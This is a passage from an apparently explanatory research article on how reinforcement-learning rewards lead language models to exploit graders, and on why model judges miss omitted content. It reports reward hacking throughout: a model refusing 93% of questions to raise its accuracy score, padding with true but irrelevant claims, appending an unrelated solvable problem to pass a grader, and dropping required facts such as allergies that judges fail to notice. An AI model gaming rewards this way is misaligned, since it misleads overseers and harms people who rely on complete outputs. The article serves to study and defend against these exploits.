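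The released KnowRL model also declines most questions. It refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. KnowRL's developers reported that accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. Accuracy rose because the metric counts only the questions that the model answers. Correct answers fell from nine to two, while wrong answers fell from about 440 to about 33. Many users would accept that trade-off, but the higher score makes it look as if the model got more questions right.

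FactGRPO, another of the five methods, uses a ratio with one small change. Its main term is $S/(1+T)$, where the added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. At a fixed precision $P$, this equals

$$\frac{PT}{1+T}$$

which grows with the number of claims. One claim that is certainly right earns 0.5, and ten earn 0.91. The change is enough to reorder the handover notes: the padded note now scores 0.86, the cut note 0.83 and the honest note 0.73. Padding has become the better exploit.

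One of the retrained FactGRPO models was asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the factual term and 0 on relevance, but the relevance term could add at most 0.1 to the reward.

Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the method's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. This shows that adding filler can exploit the reward, but it is weak evidence that training taught the model to do so. Every method that produced long answers had a similar share of responses with filler. The FactGRPO run also lasted only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and its average reward barely changed. When human checkers reached a consensus on an automatic "irrelevant" label, they agreed with it only 55% of the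 time, so the true share is probably lower than 36%.

FAITH, a method built around short questions, seems to show the opposite exploit. In biographies it averaged 0.4 supported claims per response, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet it had the highest precision of any method (0.374, against 0.351 for the untrained model). Its reward can credit incomplete answers because it accepts any part of the reference answer. According to the paper's main text, this reward favours brevity.

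An appendix suggests that FAITH's one-word answers came from supervised training on short answers rather than from the reward. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during that training, before reinforcement learning began, and then stayed at 3. The model had copied the length of its training examples and the reward did not reverse this, so the one-word answers are not an exploit.

FAITH's results also depend heavily on how the metric treats an answer with no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of zero. Excluding these answers would have raised FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, from 0.101 to 0.781. Each would have counted as fully correct under the convention that Wang, Yang and colleagues used.

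### Rewards that check only the final answer

A reward that ignores part of the output can also lead a model to leave that part out. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks the company's policies. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a decision. When the reward depended on whether the decision matched the correct label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50. Some were meaningless and ended in just "true" or "false".

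The grader did not score the explanation, but that does not fully explain why it got shorter, because the reward did not penalize length. The training algorithm probably contributed. A common version of GRPO divides each output's contribution to the update by its length, so each word of a short correct output is reinforced more strongly than each word of a long one. The Meta researchers changed how they normalized rewards to reduce a length bias in the updates.

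Measured factual errors fell as the explanations got shorter. The researchers attribute most of the drop to shorter explanations containing fewer statements that could be wrong. They found no improvement in how well the model based its reasoning on the policy and content it was given.

To bring the reasoning back, they added one reward for staying within a target length and another for meeting a rubric on the quality of the reasoning. On one task, Qwen3-8B's F1 score for detecting violations stayed at 0.49 with the length reward and rose to 0.61 with both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with both. The confidence intervals overlap, but the increases suggest that good reasoning helped the models reach the right decision as well as explain it.

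Whether a missing explanation counts as a removing exploit depends on what the task requires. A moderator handling an appeal needs the reasons for a label, while an automatic filter can work with the label alone. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model learned to pick the better of two research ideas. The reward covered only the answer and its format. Late in training, the outputs became very long and the reward dropped sharply. Output length then fell to nine tokens, just enough to give the answer in the right format, and the reward recovered to roughly its earlier level. These short outputs were enough for someone who wanted only a prediction, but not for someone who wanted to check the reasoning.

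*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows that, in models that answer questions about audio, the reward can easily push response length in either direction. Responses shrank to almost nothing under standard GRPO, because terse answers earned the outcome reward without any reasoning. When the paper's own reward was used without its length penalty, responses grew without limit.

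Even a reward meant to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning can lead the model to leave reasoning out. *CRoS* (2026) examines rewards that delete part of a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes, which is taken to show that the answer depended on the deleted part. A model can also pass this test by putting little useful information in its reasoning, because its answer is then closer to a guess and likely to change whichever part is deleted. Models trained with these rewards wrote shorter reasoning that often failed to derive the final answer.

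### Length penalties

Developers often penalize length directly, either to counter padding or to reduce the cost of long reasoning. A simple version of the reward is

$$R = c - \lambda n$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Deleting a passage of $m$ tokens raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than $\lambda m$. Pure repetition always meets this condition. So does a useful passage that is long enough in proportion to its effect on the answer. If the grader checks only the final answer, a warning that the reader needs is as easy to delete as repetition.

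Experiments with reasoning models fit this account. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that shorter responses were more likely to be correct early in training, but this advantage faded. A larger length penalty made both response length and training accuracy fall faster. The researchers conclude that policies can move from cutting redundant reasoning to thinking too little.

Some shortening is still worthwhile. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods of length control on three models and two kinds of task. Individual answers did not keep getting more accurate as outputs got longer. A model's most common answer improved with length, but its answers varied more from one attempt to the next. The best penalty strength differed between methods and models, so developers cannot simply copy a setting that worked elsewhere.

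Comparing outputs within a group also causes a problem when every attempt fails. Suppose four answers are all wrong, so each gets 0 for correctness, and the shortest earns a length bonus of 0.1. The mean is 0.025, so the shortest answer scores 0.075 above it, and training makes that short wrong answer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that performance collapsed in all its experiments when compression training went on too long, and attributes the collapse to this flaw. The algorithm applied the compression reward without distinguishing prompts where every attempt succeeded from prompts where every attempt failed.

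*HMPO* (2026) avoids this by giving no reward to wrong or empty answers, however short they are. This would not protect a required explanation that the correctness check ignores.

Summaries give clearer evidence that length penalties can remove required content, because the effect on the model that reads them can be measured. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), one model summarizes unfinished reasoning and a solver continues from the summary. Training the summarizer with a length penalty produced summaries with a median length of 139 tokens, and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers preferred a reward that favoured summaries that let the solver continue much as it would have from the full reasoning. Training with that reward produced summaries with a median length of 419 tokens, which suggests that the shorter ones had left out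 information the solver needed.

*Beyond Truncation* (2026) tested the instruction "Be concise" on three open models, which shortened their answers by 36% to 50%. The models wrote different, smaller answers rather than just deleting repetition. An instruction in a prompt is not a training reward, but training with a length penalty also selects among the short drafts the model tends to write.

A model rewarded for brevity can still end up padding its output. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts and gave the highest reward to summaries of exactly 20 characters. The model ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Once all eight drafts for a prompt were equally long, training had no shorter draft to reinforce, and the model stopped improving.

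### Different exploits from the same grader

The way a reward combines a grader's judgments can determine which exploit the policy learns. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check solutions to maths problems. This grader marks each step as correct or incorrect, with reasons, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards.

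When the reward depended only on the grader's final verdict, with no check on format, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The grader judged the appended problem and passed the whole output. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. This is a removing exploit even though it adds text, because the appended solution hides the lack of an answer to the original problem.

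The researchers then required exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that check, the verdict worked well as a reward. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained by checking its answers against the correct ones.

Another reward gave some of the credit to individual steps:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the grader marks correct, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is positive and 0 if not. Like the ratio of supported claims, $k/n$ rises when the policy adds safe steps. If a solution has nine correct steps out of ten, $k/n$ is 0.90, and splitting each correct step in two raises it to 18/19, or 0.95. The policy did learn to split steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, breaking simple additions into several intermediate calculations.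 This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four formulas the researchers compared.

Dividing each step's score by the number of steps had the opposite effect. Each correct step in a ten-step solution gets 0.1, while a correct solution written as one step gets 1. The ten scores add up to the same total, but the algorithm subtracts the average step score from each one before adding them up, so it subtracts that average ten times from the ten-step solution and once from the one-step solution. As long as the average is positive, fewer steps give a higher result, and the policy learned to put entire solutions inside a single step marker.

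When the policy's solutions fell to one step, it had removed the divisions between steps but not necessarily any of the reasoning, so the change may not be a removing exploit. Rahman and colleagues note that the grader still tried to read the single step as several implicit ones. If the task requires separate steps, perhaps so that a teacher can mark them, then removing the divisions removes required content. Otherwise, the only way to tell whether anything is missing is to compare the working itself.

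## Why automated graders miss what is absent

A grader can deduct marks for a missing fact only if it detects the omission. If a padded handover note includes a sentence about visiting hours, the grader can check whether that sentence is true and whether the next nurse needs it. But when a shortened note leaves out the patient's allergy, nothing in the text shows the omission. To detect it, the grader must already have information about the allergy or find it in the patient's records.

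If this explanation is right, language model graders should catch bad additions more often than omissions, and a list of required content should help them find what is missing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support both predictions. Nearly all tested graders on finished texts, so they show what a grader would fail to catch, but not what a policy would learn.

### Finding deleted lines

A grader might miss an omission because it lacks information about what the text should contain. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by giving models a complete original next to a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models had to list the missing lines, which a simple program could have done perfectly. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub.

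Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on did best of the 14 models, with an average F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on code changes.

For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and code changes, about as often as they had deleted lines before. Three models asked to find the insertions scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Their scores on deletions were lower by an average of 56.9%, apparently in percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, scored 30.2% on deletions from poems.

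This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between additions and removals in ordinary grading. A line about Harry Potter is out of place in a poem, so a model may be able to spot it by style alone. Padding that resembles the rest of an answer would be harder to find.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. Attention works by matching against a "key" at each position in the text, and a deleted line has no position and therefore no key. To test this idea, they marked each place where they had deleted a line. Using the words "missing line" as the marker raised F1 by an average of 41.9% relative to the unmarked version. The average gain across that marker and a row of underscores was 35.7%.

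The gain fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a marker also reveals the location and number of gaps, which would help any reader. Markers aren't a practical remedy either, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

The models in this test date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Reasoning improved two models' scores by an average of 7.9%, but added about 8,000 tokens of output per task, more than the average input length.

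### A test with clinical notes

Graders usually see only one version of a text, which makes their job harder than comparing two. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with notes of medical consultations, which doctors increasingly leave to AI "scribes". The judge, a language model, reads the consultation transcript and the note, then scores the note or flags it as faulty.

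To measure omissions, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. They could not start from clinicians' own reference notes, because their audit found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 that they checked. They built the notes in four steps instead:

1. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note.
2. Three separate model checks looked for unsupported facts, trivial or missing ones, and information that could not have come from the transcript.
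3. A model used the corrected list to repair the reference note, which gave a clean version.
4. The researchers made a flawed copy by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.

After the third step, 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. Removing a single fact was also difficult, because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed verification, mostly because part of the fact survived or the note no longer read naturally.

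The result was 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. The main tests left out five of the omission pairs. In 150 of the remaining 293, no trace of the omitted fact survived. In 86 a fragment was left, and in 57 the note still stated the fact elsewhere.

The main measure is *paired discrimination*, which records how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean version, with ties counting as half:

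$$D = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the number in which the flawed note scored lower, and $T$ is the number of ties. A judge that guessed at random would get 0.5. One of the judges scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585. In the other 10% of pairs, it scored the note with the omission higher.

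Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs using the same GPT-family model. Some judges checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that the note was complete. The designs also varied in whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The lowest figure, exactly 0.500, came from a judge that was not asked to look for omissions. The highest came from a judge that checked completeness, gave scores, and answered eight times.

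Differences in severity account for little of the gap between omissions and the other planted errors. The researchers' rubric rated nearly all the additions and alterations as critical, but only about half of the omissions. Even on critical omissions, the best design reached only 0.683, compared with 0.939 on additions and alterations. Most of the omissions also came from a later round of construction than the additions and alterations, but counting only the omissions from that round made the gap slightly wider.

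Outside a test, a judge sees a single note, with no clean copy for comparison, and must decide whether to flag it. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The designs that gave a verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of clean ones.

A newer or different model can do better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, two of the designs scored 0.951 and 0.961 on additions and alterations, but still scored much lower on omissions, at 0.551 and 0.683. The version that checked completeness detected some omissions with few false alarms, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean notes.

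Physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is unexpected, because nothing in the explanation about missing sentences is specific to machines, so it would seem to apply to people too.

### Instructions, votes and prompt searches

When Fox and colleagues added completeness to the judge's instructions, the judge flagged more notes with omissions but also more complete notes, so it was little better at telling them apart. Asking for scores made the judge flag fewer notes of both kinds, and asking eight times instead of once helped slightly. Each change raised paired discrimination on omissions by only about 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

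The judge used by Composo, the researchers' company, had instructions that included the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line had no benefit, but adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.556, and few services would accept a judge that flags about one clean note in eight.

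The researchers also tried GEPA, an automatic method in which a language model reads descriptions of a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the consultations used to choose it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs.

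Language models also had difficulty detecting incomplete answers in another medical study. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether chatbot answers to patients' questions were complete. They measured the models' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen complete answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Excluding one circular test, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

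Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps raised one Llama judge's F1 for detecting incomplete answers from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to judges flagging more answers overall. That explains only part of this judge's gain, because its AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63. The same change lowered GPT-5 Mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, so it was not a reliable remedy.

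Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their accounts of what was missing fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician identified a missing warning against weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the judge identified missing general warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A policy trained against that judge could learn to add the general warnings and still leave out the specific one.

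This study did not include planted additions, so it cannot show that judges find omissions harder to detect than additions. GPT-4.1 helped label one of its two datasets by checking answers against criteria written by clinicians. In the other dataset, clinicians marked the omissions themselves, and the best AUC was only 0.56.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved more when Fox and colleagues replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about named facts. They tried this in two ways.

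One automated grader uses a pipeline of several model calls to check a note against its transcript. The first call lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note, so the note's gaps cannot influence the list. A second call removes weak or duplicate facts and rates the importance of the rest. The pipeline then checks whether the note contains each fact and rechecks any that seem absent. If a critical fact is absent, it flags the note and names the fact.

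The other was a single prompt from an earlier GEPA search, which had the judge list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It worked poorly at first because the researchers had not allowed the judges any separate reasoning and had capped their answers at 1,024 tokens. With a larger reasoning budget, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag anything below 10.

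The table compares these methods with the best of the eight original designs. It also includes a simpler per-fact judge, which listed about 62 facts per consultation without removing the minor ones.

| Judge | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, additions and alterations | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best original design | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
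| Simple per-fact judge | 0.809 | 0.712 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both working methods missed most omissions. They did better on critical omissions, where the pipeline found 39.7% and the single prompt found 58.9%. The single prompt cost about $0.05 per note, compared with about $0.45 for the pipeline, but it returned only a score, so someone would have to reread the note to find out what was wrong.

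The list explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes not used in any of the prompt searches, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions, which rose to 0.634 when the pipeline's list was added to its prompt. A simpler version of the pipeline, which used a similar list but gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. Apparently, a judge that gives one overall score can have a list of required facts in its prompt and still fail to lower the score when one is absent.

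More reasoning also helped some judges. It raised the score of the judge without the list from 0.570 to 0.670, almost exactly the single prompt's score with the same budget on those notes. The researchers did not test whether this judge, with more reasoning, could also flag omissions with few false alarms. The 36.9% detection rate may therefore come more from reasoning than from the instruction to list facts. The pipeline is stronger evidence for listing, since a judge with both the list and extra reasoning reached only 0.699.

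A judge can also miss omissions because of how it combines its verdicts. On the same smaller set, the pipeline found an average of 95.3% of the listed facts in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. With the same verdicts and the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%. A reward based on average coverage would have the same weakness, because with 38 equally weighted facts, leaving out an allergy would lower the score by less than 3%.

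The pipeline could have had an advantage because, like the procedure that created the test, it begins by listing facts from the transcript. But the simple per-fact judge made its list with different prompts and a different model and found omissions about as well, so this advantage is probably not the main explanation for the pipeline's performance. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best original design disagreed, without knowing which judgement came from which, and agreed with the pipeline's every time. The physician was one of the paper's authors, and no clinician outside the team has confirmed the omission labels. The team designed the pipeline and sells evaluation tools. It has released the prompts and most of the judgements, so others can check the results.

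A further test used 261 notes from three commercial scribes. With the same rules, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and the single prompt flagged 85.1%. The pipeline also flagged 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had found no errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been correct, because real notes leave out more than the review was likely to catch. After the researchers lowered its cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Anyone using this method would need to set the cut-off again for their own notes.

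### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both working methods failed when a note was missing its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

It is debatable whether the judges were wrong. If a handover note has nothing under "Allergies" but its plan says to avoid penicillin because of an allergy, anyone who reads the whole note can still find the fact, so recall has not fallen. But a nurse who checks only the allergy heading would miss it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the removed one.

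Without these cases, the pipeline would detect 31% of omissions and the single prompt 44%. Both would still miss most of them, including many that left no trace of the fact.

### What a policy could gain from these blind spots

Training compares drafts written for the same prompt, so a judge's paired discrimination matters more in training than the share of single notes it flags. If a judge's paired discrimination on omissions is 0.5, the policy loses no reward on average by leaving out a fact.

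It can even pay to leave the fact out. The judge that checked only whether the transcript supported the note, with one verdict per note, passed 91.1% of clean notes, 90.4% of notes with omissions and 16.0% of notes with additions or alterations. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a flag earns 0, and the policy has probability $p$ of remembering a dose correctly. If a wrong dose is as easy to catch as the planted errors, stating the dose has an expected reward of

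$$0.911p + 0.160(1 - p)$$

while omitting it earns 0.904. Stating the dose is better only when $p$ is above about 0.99. The exact threshold means little, because the difference between the pass rates for clean notes and notes with omissions is within chance. But the calculation shows why a policy would tend to drop any fact it was not almost sure of.

The simple per-fact judge had the opposite weakness. Its paired discrimination was 0.809 on omissions and 0.712 on additions and alterations, and the pipeline showed the same reversal. An invented fact doesn't reduce the share of required facts in a note, just as an extra sentence doesn't reduce a rubric-coverage score. How well a language model detects omissions therefore depends on what it has to check. Training a policy only against a per-fact judge would do little to discourage padding.

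Researchers may also undercount exploits that remove material, because omissions are hard to see. Dai and colleagues used a language model to sort cases. If it overlooked missing content as these judges did, the true share of bare-minimum answers could be higher than the 1% they reported.

### Rubrics that give credit for missing content

A rubric names the items a grader should look for, so the grader doesn't have to work out what might be missing. Graders can still mark an item as present when it is not. This happened in roughly 70% of the cases of wrongful credit that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, either because the answer met only part of a criterion or because the grader inferred something the answer did not state.

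A criterion for the handover note might be "states the penicillin allergy and the reaction it caused". A grader may award the point to a note that says only "allergic to penicillin". It might also accept "continue usual monitoring" for a criterion that requires a blood test at six o'clock. Both criteria name the missing item, so the lack of a list of required items cannot explain the mistakes. The grader seems to award the point because the note contains related text.

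The 70% is a share only of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, so it doesn't show how often a grader misses an omission. But the partly met criteria are a reason to split compound criteria, so that an answer can't earn the whole point by meeting only one part. When Fox and colleagues listed facts from transcripts, they likewise allowed only one fact per item.

### When a model has to write the list

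Listing the facts in a transcript is easier than deciding what an answer should contain without one. In the study of clinical notes, the listing method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had recorded for the same consultations. DeLucia and colleagues tried a similar approach on patients' questions, having a model write a checklist for each question with two similar questions as examples. On the dataset where clinicians had marked the omissions, judges using these checklists had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51, about what chance would give. A checklist doesn't help a judge find omissions if it lacks the points that clinicians consider essential.

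*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models judge single items with how well they write out a complete list. In one test, the model saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fitted. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The models were given the rule and all the words, so lack of knowledge does not explain the gap between judging and listing. When asked to write the rule as a short program, they scored about 0.99.

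The models answered without a reasoning stage. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, its gap shrank from 0.259 to 0.008. Newer models can therefore largely avoid the problem when a short rule defines the list, but no such rule defines what a nurse needs to know about a patient.

Asking a model to review the list may not fix it. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and found that models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. To detect a missing item, a model has to generate that item itself, whereas a wrongly included one is already on the list to be checked. Repeated reviews could therefore remove wrongly included items without adding the missing ones.

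A missing item has different effects in an answer key and in a rubric. If an answer key lacks a valid answer, the grader marks that answer wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained policies with model-written keys, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with a complete key. The loss was 18.5 points on a synonym task where the reference list was itself incomplete. With a rubric that lacks a required fact, the policy can leave that fact out without losing any reward, even when the grader makes no mistakes.

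## Whether human readers miss it too

People, like language model judges, might have trouble noticing missing content. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), a paper on AI-written notes of medical visits, argues that they do, because a clinician who reviews a note has to recall whatever it leaves out.

That paper does not test the argument, and other evidence is mixed. A study of physicians found no such asymmetry, while experiments in psychology and economics suggest that people learn poorly from absent cues and give too little weight to missing information.

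### Doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, ran a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits fixed these problems.

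According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

This study is the most direct evidence against the claim that people overlook omissions more than additions, but it is small. If the four drafts were evenly split, each catch rate is based on 40 decisions (20 physicians, two drafts). At catch rates of around 30%, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. A gap as large as the one between language model judges' scores on additions and omissions therefore looks unlikely, but a moderate gap could easily have gone undetected.

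The physicians may also not have read the drafts closely. In a survey, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Someone who skims a draft will miss both a wrong dose and a missing warning, regardless of which is harder to find when reading carefully.

The study also leaves open whether doctors would miss omissions more often than unneeded text. The planted errors that were not omissions were false statements, which can look exactly like true ones, whereas unneeded text, such as three extra paragraphs about handwashing, is hard to overlook.

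### Learning from an absent cue

The *feature-positive effect* is the finding that animals and people learn a rule more easily when the presence of a cue signals the outcome than when its absence does. Jenkins and Sainsbury (1969, 1970) studied it in pigeons. The birds saw a lighted key on every trial, sometimes with a black dot on it. Pecking brought food when the dot was present for one group and when it was absent for the other.

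The dot was equally informative in both cases, since its presence or absence always indicated whether food was available. Yet the birds for which the dot meant food were clearly better at learning to tell the two kinds of trial apart. Hearst later replicated the effect with a Pavlovian procedure, in which food does not depend on what the bird does. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found that adult humans also learned more easily from a cue's presence than from its absence.

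Whether people learn to recognize padded notes faster than notes with something missing depends on what they are trying to learn. Suppose a new nurse is told which handover notes were good and which were bad, and the bad ones all lack an allergy line. A nurse who looks for what the bad notes have in common has to notice an absence, but one who looks for what the good notes have in common can notice the allergy line itself. In the second case, the feature-positive effect would help the nurse learn the rule. This application of the effect is an inference, but it suggests that asking readers to find faults puts them at a disadvantage with omissions, and that asking them to confirm required content may not.

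Visual search shows a related asymmetry. People asked to find a circle with a line through it take about the same time no matter how many plain circles surround it. When they look for a plain circle among circles with lines, each extra circle makes the search longer. According to feature-integration theory, the visual system registers a line anywhere in the display at once, but people have to check for a missing line one circle at a time.

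In that task, people know exactly what is missing and still take longer to find it. The reader of a handover note often doesn't know what is missing. However, the experiment measures how quickly people search simple shapes, so it is only loosely related to how many omissions a careful reader would catch.

### Judging from the information given

Research on consumers comes closer to what a reader does with an incomplete text. Psychologists call insensitivity to missing or unknown information *omission neglect*. For example, a shopper who reads about three features of a camera should hold a more cautious opinion than one who reads about eight, but often doesn't.

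In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) ran three experiments to investigate why people's judgements often take little account of how many attributes they know about, and why evaluations based on limited information tend to be more extreme and confident than they should be. They propose that people overestimate the importance of whatever information they have.

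A reader who behaved this way would probably be satisfied with the shortened handover note, because nothing in its five sentences suggests that five other facts are missing.

Later work by Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information when they thought about a decision in concrete rather than abstract terms. This greater sensitivity applied to both primary and secondary features and led to more moderate judgements. People may also notice gaps more easily if they learn which attributes matter before they choose a product.

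These results support omission neglect, but they are not fully independent replications, since Kardes co-wrote both papers. The studies measure how strong people's opinions are, or whether people respond to missing information at all, but they do not plant equal numbers of omissions and unneeded additions and compare how many of each people find. A person could notice that a camera's battery life is missing and still not adjust their opinion of the camera.

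When the reward is based on human ratings, the policy benefits from an omission whenever the rating does not fall, whether the rater missed the omission or noticed it and did not mind.

### When silence should count as bad news

Economists argue that hiding information should fail as long as readers ask why someone would hide it, even if they don't know the hidden fact. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure attributes this argument to Grossman and Hart (1980), on takeover bids; Grossman (1981), on warranties and product quality; and Milgrom (1981).

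Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The seller can reveal the true number or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would guess the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by revealing it.
2. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. The seller with a 3 would now reveal it.
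3. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 would reveal it too.
4. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak, so buyers can treat silence as a 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. Sellers eventually gain nothing by hiding a bad number, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who doesn't disclose theirs.

The result depends on how buyers interpret silence. Suppose half of them reason this way and guess 1, while the other half treat silence as uninformative and guess 3. The average guess is 2, so a seller with a 1 gains a point by staying silent. A fairly large minority of trusting buyers is enough for the seller to benefit from concealment.

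Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game, played for cash, in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on what the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

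The experimenters also asked participants what they expected others to do. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions matched their own stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failing to act on a correct judgement.

Sunita Sah's *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes a similar result from a series of experiments, in which people were too forgiving when a marketer deliberately left out relevant information. Some may not have noticed the omission, but Sah points out that even people who do notice may fail to draw the right conclusion.

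A language model can end up in the senders' position without accurate beliefs about its readers. If raters give full marks to answers that leave out an unwelcome caveat, training makes such answers more likely. The lack of feedback is also a concern, because a person who rates a chatbot's answer seldom finds out later what it should have included. Both points are inferences from a game with a known set of possible messages. Real omissions are harder to be sceptical about, because a reader who doesn't know that a caveat exists cannot wonder why it is missing. A handover note may also leave out allergies simply because the patient has none.

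### What the reader can compare the output with

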